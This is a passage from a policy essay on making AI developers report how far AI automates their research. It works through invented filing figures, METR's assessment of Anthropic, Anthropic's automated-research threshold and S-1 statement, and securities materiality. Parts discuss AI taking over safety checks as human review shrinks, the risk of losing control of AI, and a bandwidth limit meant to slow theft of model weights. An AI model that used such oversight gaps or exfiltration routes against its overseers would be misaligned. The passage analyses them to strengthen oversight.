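| Category | Share of research compute | Autonomous share of that compute | Share of AI output that people examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and experiments | 50% | 30% → 60% | 20% → 5% |
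| Training data | 30% | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Choosing research directions | 5% | 5% → 20% | 100% → 50% |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 15% | 20% → 40% | 40% → 15% |

If the first column was the same in both quarters, the official can work out how much of all research compute now goes to autonomous work:

(0.5 × 60%) + (0.3 × 70%) + (0.05 × 20%) + (0.15 × 40%) = 58%

The same sum for the previous quarter gives 33%, so the total rose very fast. The most important part of that change is the rise from 5% to 20% in choosing research directions, which barely affects the total because this work uses so little compute that it contributes only one percentage point to the 58%. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. AI cannot fully automate research until it can do the tasks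 at the top, so the official should worry more about this rise than about the larger one in engineering.

The falling review rates could mean that staff have become careless or that they have too much to read. To find out, the official needs the number of outputs. Suppose AI agents produced 40,000 code changes and experiment reports in the first category last quarter, and staff reviewed 8,000 of them. This quarter the agents produced 200,000, and staff reviewed 10,000. Staff reviewed more, but the number left unreviewed rose from 32,000 to 190,000.

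If eight people did all of this quarter's reviewing full-time, each examined about 20 outputs per working day, or one every 24 minutes. That may be enough time to review a small code change but probably not an experiment that ran for a week, so the company would have trouble showing that its reviewers could assess each action properly.

The last row of the table shows that AI does more of the checking of the company's AI, and that people are less involved in those checks. The public would get a summary of this row, which seems the right choice if only one row can be published. But readers would not learn that AI had started to choose the company's research directions.

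The official still could not tell whether the company's models were improving faster, because the agents might be running thousands of useless experiments. The filing would also need a measure of results. Toner and colleagues suggest the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in training, which some companies already track. If better methods used to halve that amount every eight months and now halve it every four, research is moving about twice as fast by this measure. The company could report the rate without describing any of the methods, although the rate itself would still interest rivals.

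### What counts as a material change

Securities law offers only limited help in defining a material change. Its four-day rule for reporting cybersecurity incidents also depends on what is material, but judges have spent decades working out what matters to a reasonable investor. Nobody has done the same for the automation of research, and an engineer who notices a change might not think of it as reportable.

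Automation will also often increase gradually. In the invented filing, the autonomous share in engineering rose from 30% to 60% over 13 weeks, or a little over two percentage points a week. The company could truthfully report no material change in any week. A regulation could close this gap by requiring a notice whenever the share in any category had moved by 10 percentage points since the last filing. Under that rule, the company would have sent its first notice in the fifth week.

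Percentage points measure change poorly when automation is nearly complete. Going from 95% to 99% is a change of only four points, but in the earlier table it tripled the speed of research. Compute shares measure work slightly differently but have a similar problem. The regulation could therefore also require a notice whenever the share left to people halves.

Some changes are easier to list than to measure. A company might remove a step where a person had to approve experiments, let AI decide which experiments to run, or begin using a new model for research. Each change has a date, and several people in the company would know about it. Listing these events as triggers would probably work better than relying on the word "material", which one of the federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act, also uses. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, quote the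 bill as covering an internal model that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted.

### Can a company distort the figures?

Compute is easier to audit than most alternatives because data centers keep logs of which programs ran on which chips. But the logs do not record whether the work was autonomous. Suppose AI agents design a training run that takes 90 million chip-hours, and running the agents takes another 10 million. If an engineer only starts the run, the company might still classify it as human work and report an autonomous share of 10%, whereas classifying it as the agents' work would make the share 100%.

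The measurement rules should therefore depend on who designed an experiment, not who started it. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by humans with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. A company could still have someone sign every design without reading it, but an examiner could compare when each design was finished with when it was signed.

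The share can also mislead when companies report it honestly. If agents came to need half as much compute for the same work, the reported share would fall. It would also fall if the company started a very large training run designed by people. A regulator should ask for the amounts of compute as well as the percentages.

Review rates are at least as easy to manipulate. A company could raise its rate by having staff look at thousands of trivial code changes while nobody checked the important ones, or by giving reviewers less time for each change. Examiners could choose the sample of changes themselves. They could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers caught, which would test the quality of review as well as the amount.

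A regulator would want several figures, because each has weaknesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of four kinds: controlled experiments, including tests of oversight systems; staff surveys; records of the research process, such as how researchers spend their time; and facts about the company, such as how much of its research budget goes to capital. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A company cannot improve such ratings by reallocating compute, but someone has to assign them, and the company knows the most about the tasks.

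METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had earlier proposed that leading developers report how much of their research spending goes to compute and how much to labor. If a company spent $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers one year, and $12 billion and $1.2 billion the next, the ratio of compute to labor spending would rise from 4 to 10. Accountants can check both amounts. However, the ratio would also rise if the company trained a bigger model without automating more of its research, and it would fall if a rival's job offers forced the company to raise salaries. A change in the ratio is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause.

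### How reliable are staff estimates?

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers, though people can badly misjudge their own speed. Anthropic used this method to get its fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview.

The best-known demonstration is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but they had taken about 19% longer with AI than without it.

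The slowdown finding is now out of date, since those programmers used tools that are nearly two years old. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. METR also still surveys staff. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 how they used AI at work. The 2025 result still matters for the gap it found between people's impressions and the measured times. Better tools may not have closed that gap, and the error could now go in either direction.

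A regulator can still track changes in the speed-up from estimates that are wrong by a constant factor. If staff always overstate the speed-up by half, they will report 3 when the true figure is 2, and 6 when it is 4, so the regulator will correctly see that it has doubled. This works only if the company asks the same questions of similar people every quarter, and if the respondents' enthusiasm does not change with each new model.

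Even a correct estimate may measure something other than the pace of research. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1.6 times. Estimates of the hours that AI replaced can also mislead, because AI does some work that a company would never have paid a person to do. One participant in the CSET workshop had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. Counting all the hours he would have needed to build them himself would greatly exaggerate how much faster his company's research was moving.

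ARI is therefore right to treat such estimates as a supplement. Researchers' answers are probably more valuable on questions that do not require a number, such as which tasks they no longer do themselves and which ones AI still gets wrong.

### Who should see the reports?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, whose draft statute appeared in the previous section, made one of the earlier proposals. They disagreed about SB 1047 but agreed on transparency. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an essay hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation, they suggested that the public should learn when a laboratory first observes a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. The laboratory would disclose that it had reached the capability but not how, and a federal office could publish the news without naming the company.

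This is a good way to protect trade secrets, since the training method is usually what a rival would most like to copy. But even without the method, the disclosure has some value to rivals, because it shows them that the goal is achievable and worth more investment. Anonymity would not last long, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and their employees talk to each other. Like Ball's later draft statute, the proposal also has the weakness of letting the laboratory's own safety plan define what counts as a major capability.

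The proposal would provide occasional public warnings, which would work well alongside the regular confidential measurements from ARI's proposal. Quarterly filings might show automation rising for a year before any model reached a capability worth announcing, and a public announcement would reach people who would never see the filings.

Fist and colleagues propose making more of the information public but requiring less of it. They want companies to publish information including how far they have automated their research, how well AI can do particular research tasks, and how they manage the risks. They argue that competitors in the US and China already understand most industry-wide technical measures, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity. Companies used to publish such information. In 2020, for example, OpenAI gave detailed information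 about GPT-3's design, training and data.

However, they would not legally require companies to publish how automated their research is. Legal duties would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Relying on voluntary publication seems too optimistic. OpenAI had far less to lose in 2020, and Toner and colleagues describe companies' current disclosures about automation as patchy. Companies may also choose figures that help them attract investors, and a regulator cannot compare companies that each publish a different measure.

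There is a reasonable argument against requiring companies to report. Some workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear, and a list of questions written into law could be hard to change once it was outdated. ARI's design addresses the second problem by putting only broad categories in the statute. Officials could also keep talking to companies informally, though the companies might become more cautious about what they said.

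METR has tested another arrangement, in which an independent evaluator sees the confidential material. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and on trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over it.

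The pilot shows that competing companies will let the same outsider examine this kind of information, at least when they can keep the evidence private. METR concluded that assessing a company periodically was much more promising for risks from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. The same reasoning applies to automation, because a company's use of AI can change a great deal between releases. Later in 2026, METR published a separate proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI during frontier development. However, a company can decline to take part in a voluntary exercise like the pilot just when its answers would be most interesting.

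The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that favored METR's time horizon, proposes much broader disclosure. Its plan for "total research transparency" would make nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation of every frontier project public almost immediately. Companies would keep model weights, much of the training data and a few other items inside guarded data centers. Members of the public could buy computing time there, run their own experiments on unfinished models and ask an AI to search the research records.

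To make stealing model weights difficult, information could leave a research data center at only about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes, so a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy it. Everything that left would also go into a public record, so somebody would have a good chance of noticing the theft.

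The main attraction is that a company would gain little from racing to find a better algorithm if its competitors could read it the same day. Outsiders could also check a company's arguments that its models are safe, instead of trusting a few officials to do so. No regulator would have to define a material change, because anyone could read the research and judge for themselves.

But the plan would abolish most trade secrets in AI research rather than protect them. It depends on an agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors from both countries, and its designers expect leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it. The designers roughly estimate that two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, or about half if researchers worked inside guarded sites but could go home, and about 14% if they could not leave or send information out. They also acknowledge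 that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. A legislature seems unlikely to adopt this plan as an ordinary disclosure law.

A milder idea is to let companies keep their algorithms but require them to offer any model they use in-house to researchers at competing companies. Competitors would then know what the model could do without relying on a report, and a company would gain less of an advantage from automating its own research. The drawback is that slower companies would catch up, which could speed up the whole field for a while. Someone would also have to ensure that companies did not give rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price.

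## Anthropic in autumn 2026: an outside assessment, its redactions and the share prospectus

No law yet specifically requires AI developers to report how much AI speeds up their research, but Anthropic let METR measure this in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had reached the AI research threshold in its safety policy.

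### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and the efficiency of training methods, headcounts, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. The quarterly filings proposed in the previous section would contain less information. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

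Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's test scores. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

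Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could place such models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees first had access. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Someone who knew only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace.

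### How firm is the doubling?

METR compared the rate of improvement in October 2026 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
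| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval makes the main analysis look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row comes from changing the analysis, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

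METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute had already been growing, so it could explain a faster rate of progress only if it had started to grow faster. METR used Anthropic's compute figures for many kinds of training to rule this out.

An illustration in Anthropic's safety policy shows how much this leaves for other causes to explain. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the rest:

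81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three years of the old progress in methods in a single year, so in this example research has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. METR's estimate uses benchmark scores instead of effective compute, so the ratio at Anthropic may differ, but the reasoning explains why METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. AI was mostly assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although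 researchers described "signs of life".

If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). A law that applied once AI alone had doubled the rate would not yet cover Anthropic, but one that applied once the rate had doubled mainly because of AI would.

Employees gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and as the previous section explained, even an accurate estimate of personal productivity is a poor guide to the pace of research.

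Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the estimate of about two. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR listed reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. The estimate might also be too high, because the index favors tasks that software can grade and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This last possibility matters for any law based on a rate, because a developer will appear to accelerate if it picks a slow period as its baseline but not if it picks a fast one.

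### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This arrangement is better than the redaction rule in the state laws, under which the company describes its own omissions.

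The withheld evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The bottlenecks matter most for predicting what happens next. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more details, which readers do not have.

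METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The public could not see this evidence and had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it in a passage quoted by Brinsa. METR also said that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a good reason not to make an evaluator's access depend on a company's goodwill.

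Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

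The first reason is an ordinary trade secret claim. The second would apply even if Anthropic had no interest in profit, and it is plausible because a rival that learned which methods had worked could skip the failed experiments. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one justified a particular deletion. Both also justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a government office that can guard secrets. thezvi relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

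Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic was entitled to drop the check because the assessment was voluntary, but under a statute, an evaluator would need the right to finish the work it had started.

### What readers can still check

Readers can compare the scores of released models with METR's account and see how much the estimate moves when METR changes its assumptions. If Anthropic later releases the internal models, outsiders can also test whether those models perform as well as their scores implied. These checks would not show that AI caused the acceleration, because the evidence for that is mostly about what happens inside the company.

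Some public figures bear on the cause. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work.

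Even if correct, figures of this kind would describe a researcher's output, while METR estimated how fast the models were improving. Outsiders had predicted that rate poorly from public information. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public can therefore confirm that something has changed at Anthropic, but it has to trust METR on the size and cause of the change.

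### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The assessment had a practical consequence because Anthropic had already written down a rate of progress that would count as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several parts:

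- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities"
- the comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models
- it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering"
- if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely

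This trigger is among the most precise any developer has written, and it avoids the word AGI. Under the policy, doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing, so the emoji polls could not have met the trigger.

Whether progress has doubled can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose an index of capability rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, and by 12 points a year over its best three generations. If it now rises by 20 points a year, progress is twice the average rate but only 1.7 times the best one, which does not count as a doubling under the company's policy. METR compared the current rate with a single earlier period, so its figure of about two does not by itself prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

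A developer can also rewrite its threshold. In 2025, Anthropic set one of its two AI research levels at the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, which is much easier than replacing the entire research staff. The current policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Before a state could enforce this threshold, it would have to show that the threshold was also part of the framework Anthropic had published under the statute.

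Reaching the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists measures the company will take, such as ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search those logs for problems. Anthropic also promises to publish risk reports on these measures, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert. The policy recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them alone.

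### Two accounts of the same risk

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports twice. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

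That report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which the public could not see. A rule requiring companies to mark and explain their redactions would not have helped, because a company redacts only what it has written into the document.

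In its 186-page second report in August, Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

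| | Anthropic's account | METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| February report | Very low risk from automated research | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
| August report | Low risk; speed-up below 2 in the public version, plausibly above 2 in the private one | Low risk, but models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July |
| November | Threshold met on expected progress | Progress on well-specified tasks has probably about doubled |

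METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but disagrees about the warning threshold. It also judges that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

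Both sides could have had their facts right. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold of 2 is then about 46%. A company can honestly report that it has probably not reached the threshold, and an outsider that it may well have. Readers who saw only "not yet" could not have known how close the estimate was. A disclosure law should therefore require the estimate and its margin of error, not only whether the developer is above or below the threshold.

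### Observed or expected

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

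This makes no difference under the policy, because either an observed or an expected doubling is enough. METR's Ajeya Cotra had gone further than the company. According to thezvi, after reading her colleagues' assessment and the policy, she thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

In a statute, the choice between the two words could determine whether a duty applied. If the law covered only observed doubling, Anthropic could say that it had nothing to report, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise from estimates that range from 1.1 to 2.9. The regulator might need another year of data, and a warning would be most useful during that year if AI progress is accelerating.

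Expected doubling can trigger a report earlier, but it depends on what the company believes about the future. A company that does not want to report can avoid making a forecast, or choose a cautious one. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 60% chance that next year's rate will be 1.8 times the old one and a 40% chance that it will be 2.4 times. The average of their forecast is:

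(0.6 × 1.8) + (0.4 × 2.4) = 2.04

So they expect a doubling on average, but also think it more likely than not that there will be no doubling. A drafter would have to choose between these readings. For a disclosure duty, a stated probability such as 25% would be better than either, since a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary report.

Regulators can find evidence of what a company expects. Companies make forecasts to decide how many chips to buy and how many people to hire, and METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. A law could require a report whenever any forecast given to the board shows a doubling within a year, or whenever a reasonable developer with the same information would expect a doubling in that time. The first version is easier to enforce, but the second also covers a company whose board has deliberately avoided asking for forecasts.

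Anthropic's statement also shows why a law should require a company to give the grounds for its conclusion. "We have met the threshold" could mean that AI already does most of the research or that the company thinks it soon will, and a regulator should respond differently to each. A regulator that received only the first half of Anthropic's sentence might have rushed to inspect models that the company considered unremarkable.

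### A trigger that needs no definition of AGI

Investors got this statement because of a much older kind of disclosure law. US securities law relies mostly on a general test of materiality rather than a list of technologies that companies must report. Under the test, which the Supreme Court adopted in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

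An event that may never happen is harder to judge. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Court weighed the event's probability against its magnitude. It took this approach from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company whose first drill hole at a Canadian site had produced a remarkable ore sample. Nobody yet knew whether the site would support a mine, but the possibility was large enough to matter.

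An AI developer can reason in the same way about an early research result. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its managers are considering three possible events in the coming year. All the numbers are invented:

| Event | Probability | Effect on the company's value | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model automates nearly all of its research | 5% | +$400 billion | +$20 billion |
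| It loses control of a model and the government shuts it down | 2% | −$300 billion | −$6 billion |
| It completes the purchase of a small data company | 90% | +$1 billion | +$0.9 billion |

The purchase is almost certain, but its expected effect is less than 0.2% of the company's value, so few investors would care. The automation of research is unlikely, but its expected effect is 4%, so it is very probably material. The loss of control has an expected effect of 1.2%, which makes it less clearly material. However, courts do not apply a fixed percentage, and investors would probably want to know about a 2% chance of losing more than half their money.

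The managers should not add the rows together. If a company had a 5% chance of doubling in value and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, the two would cancel out, but a reasonable investor would want to know about both.

Nobody in this example had to decide whether the model was AGI. The test also stays current, because investors' concerns change with the technology. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgment, using its own probabilities, and a court may not review that judgment until years later. A manager who puts the chance of automated research at 0.1% instead of 5% reduces the first row to $0.4 billion, though emails to colleagues might later show that the manager held a different opinion.

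The penalties for a misleading S-1 can be far larger than those in the state AI laws, such as California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement or the omission of a material fact that the rules required, and they generally do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. If they paid $50 billion for new shares and the price fell by 20% because of an omission, they could claim up to $10 billion.

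However, this threat works much better against hiding bad news than against hiding progress. If a company conceals that its research is going twice as fast as people think, its shares will probably rise when the truth comes out, and the buyers will have no loss to sue over. Investors' lawyers therefore have little reason to look for an undisclosed breakthrough, which is what a law about progress toward AGI would most need to uncover.

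### What the prospectus discloses about recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's short statement to investors declared the threshold met on expected progress. Under the policy's definition, the company was in effect telling them that it expects its models to improve at least twice as fast as they did without much help from AI, that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. This is an official warning about the early stages of recursive self-improvement, but it falls far short of a claim that models can train their own successors alone.

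An investor also has to read the policy to learn this. The statement gives no rate of progress or date for the expected doubling, and it does not identify the research that led the company to expect one. METR's figure of about two was public by then, so investors could combine the documents, but like other readers they could not see the redacted evidence.

### What a company may keep from investors

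The Supreme Court held in *Basic* and again in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company may stay silent about a material fact unless a rule requires disclosure or silence would make something it has said misleading. The rules for an S-1 require disclosures including the main risks to the business and known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its finances. They do not specifically require benchmark scores or the share of research that AI does.

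Companies can therefore usually protect a trade secret by describing only its consequences. A company can warn in its S-1 that AI may soon speed up research and that this brings new dangers, without explaining the training method responsible. Companies must also attach their important contracts, but may black out terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential. An AGI clause like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI would be hard to black out because so much money depended on it.

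After the sale, the company must also file the quarterly reports and four-day notices on which ARI modeled its plan, but a scientific discovery is not among the events that require a notice. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, the court accepted that the company had a good reason to keep its ore discovery secret while it was still buying the surrounding land, but the employees who bought shares in the meantime broke the law. An AI company could similarly keep a breakthrough quiet while it used the new model to build the next one, if its insiders did not trade and its public statements remained accurate.

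The rule against half-truths limits this freedom. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share prospectus can be misleading if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Suppose a prospectus stated that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of research, while the company had described a doubling as plausible in an internal document. Buyers could argue that the company had left out an important doubt. The company could reasonably reply that its best estimate was less than a doubling, and that *Omnicare* does not require it to mention every contrary fact. Even so, the risk of a lawsuit gives its lawyers a reason to mention the doubt.

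Forecasts carry a further risk in a first share sale. Congress gave public companies special protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that include proper warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. A company therefore has to be more careful with forecasts in its S-1 than in later quarterly reports.

### Harms to people who own no shares

Securities law protects people who buy and sell securities. Harm to anyone else counts under that law only if it is likely to cost the company money, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI system might not cost the company money.

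Suppose the $500 billion company believes that there is a 1% chance that its next model will help cause a disaster costing other people $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone could prove the company's responsibility. Their expected loss is then:

1% × 10% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

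This is 0.1% of the company's value and one fortieth of the expected harm to everyone else. The company could reasonably decide that investors would not care about the risk, even though the public certainly would. A claim would be even less likely to succeed after a disaster that destroyed the courts and stock markets.

Legislators could widen the test. The EU's sustainability reporting rules use "double materiality", under which a large company reports the effects of its business on people and the environment as well as the effects on its own finances. An equivalent rule for AI would make the $20 billion the relevant number in this example. The company would still have to estimate the 1%, and the market would be less help in checking that estimate because the people at risk do not trade on it.

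Timing is also a problem. Anthropic filed an S-1 because it wanted to sell shares to the public in 2026, not because of anything its models could do. A developer that raises money privately must not defraud its investors, but it need not publish a prospectus. It can give them its forecasts under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else may learn nothing until it decides to go public.

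## xAI's lawsuit over training data and the limits of trade secret protection

If a legislature orders AI developers to publish information they now keep secret, a developer might argue that the order takes its property. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is making that argument in court against a California law on training data. According to Swift (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered whether a state's AI transparency law is constitutional. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undo other such laws, including ones not yet passed.

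### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. There is no compute or revenue threshold, so a small company has the same duty as OpenAI. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover, which include:

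- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Only the last of these has much to do with progress toward AGI, because it shows whether AI helped make the training material. But the developer can answer yes without saying how much.

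Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 does not let developers redact trade secrets. It has no enforcement provision of its own. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) expects the attorney general to rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers claim trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. They give the example of legal data. Many developers would take court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might train a better model. A rival that learned about the source could use it too. The motion also describes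 how xAI guards this information, with confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees can open which datasets, and simulated break-ins.

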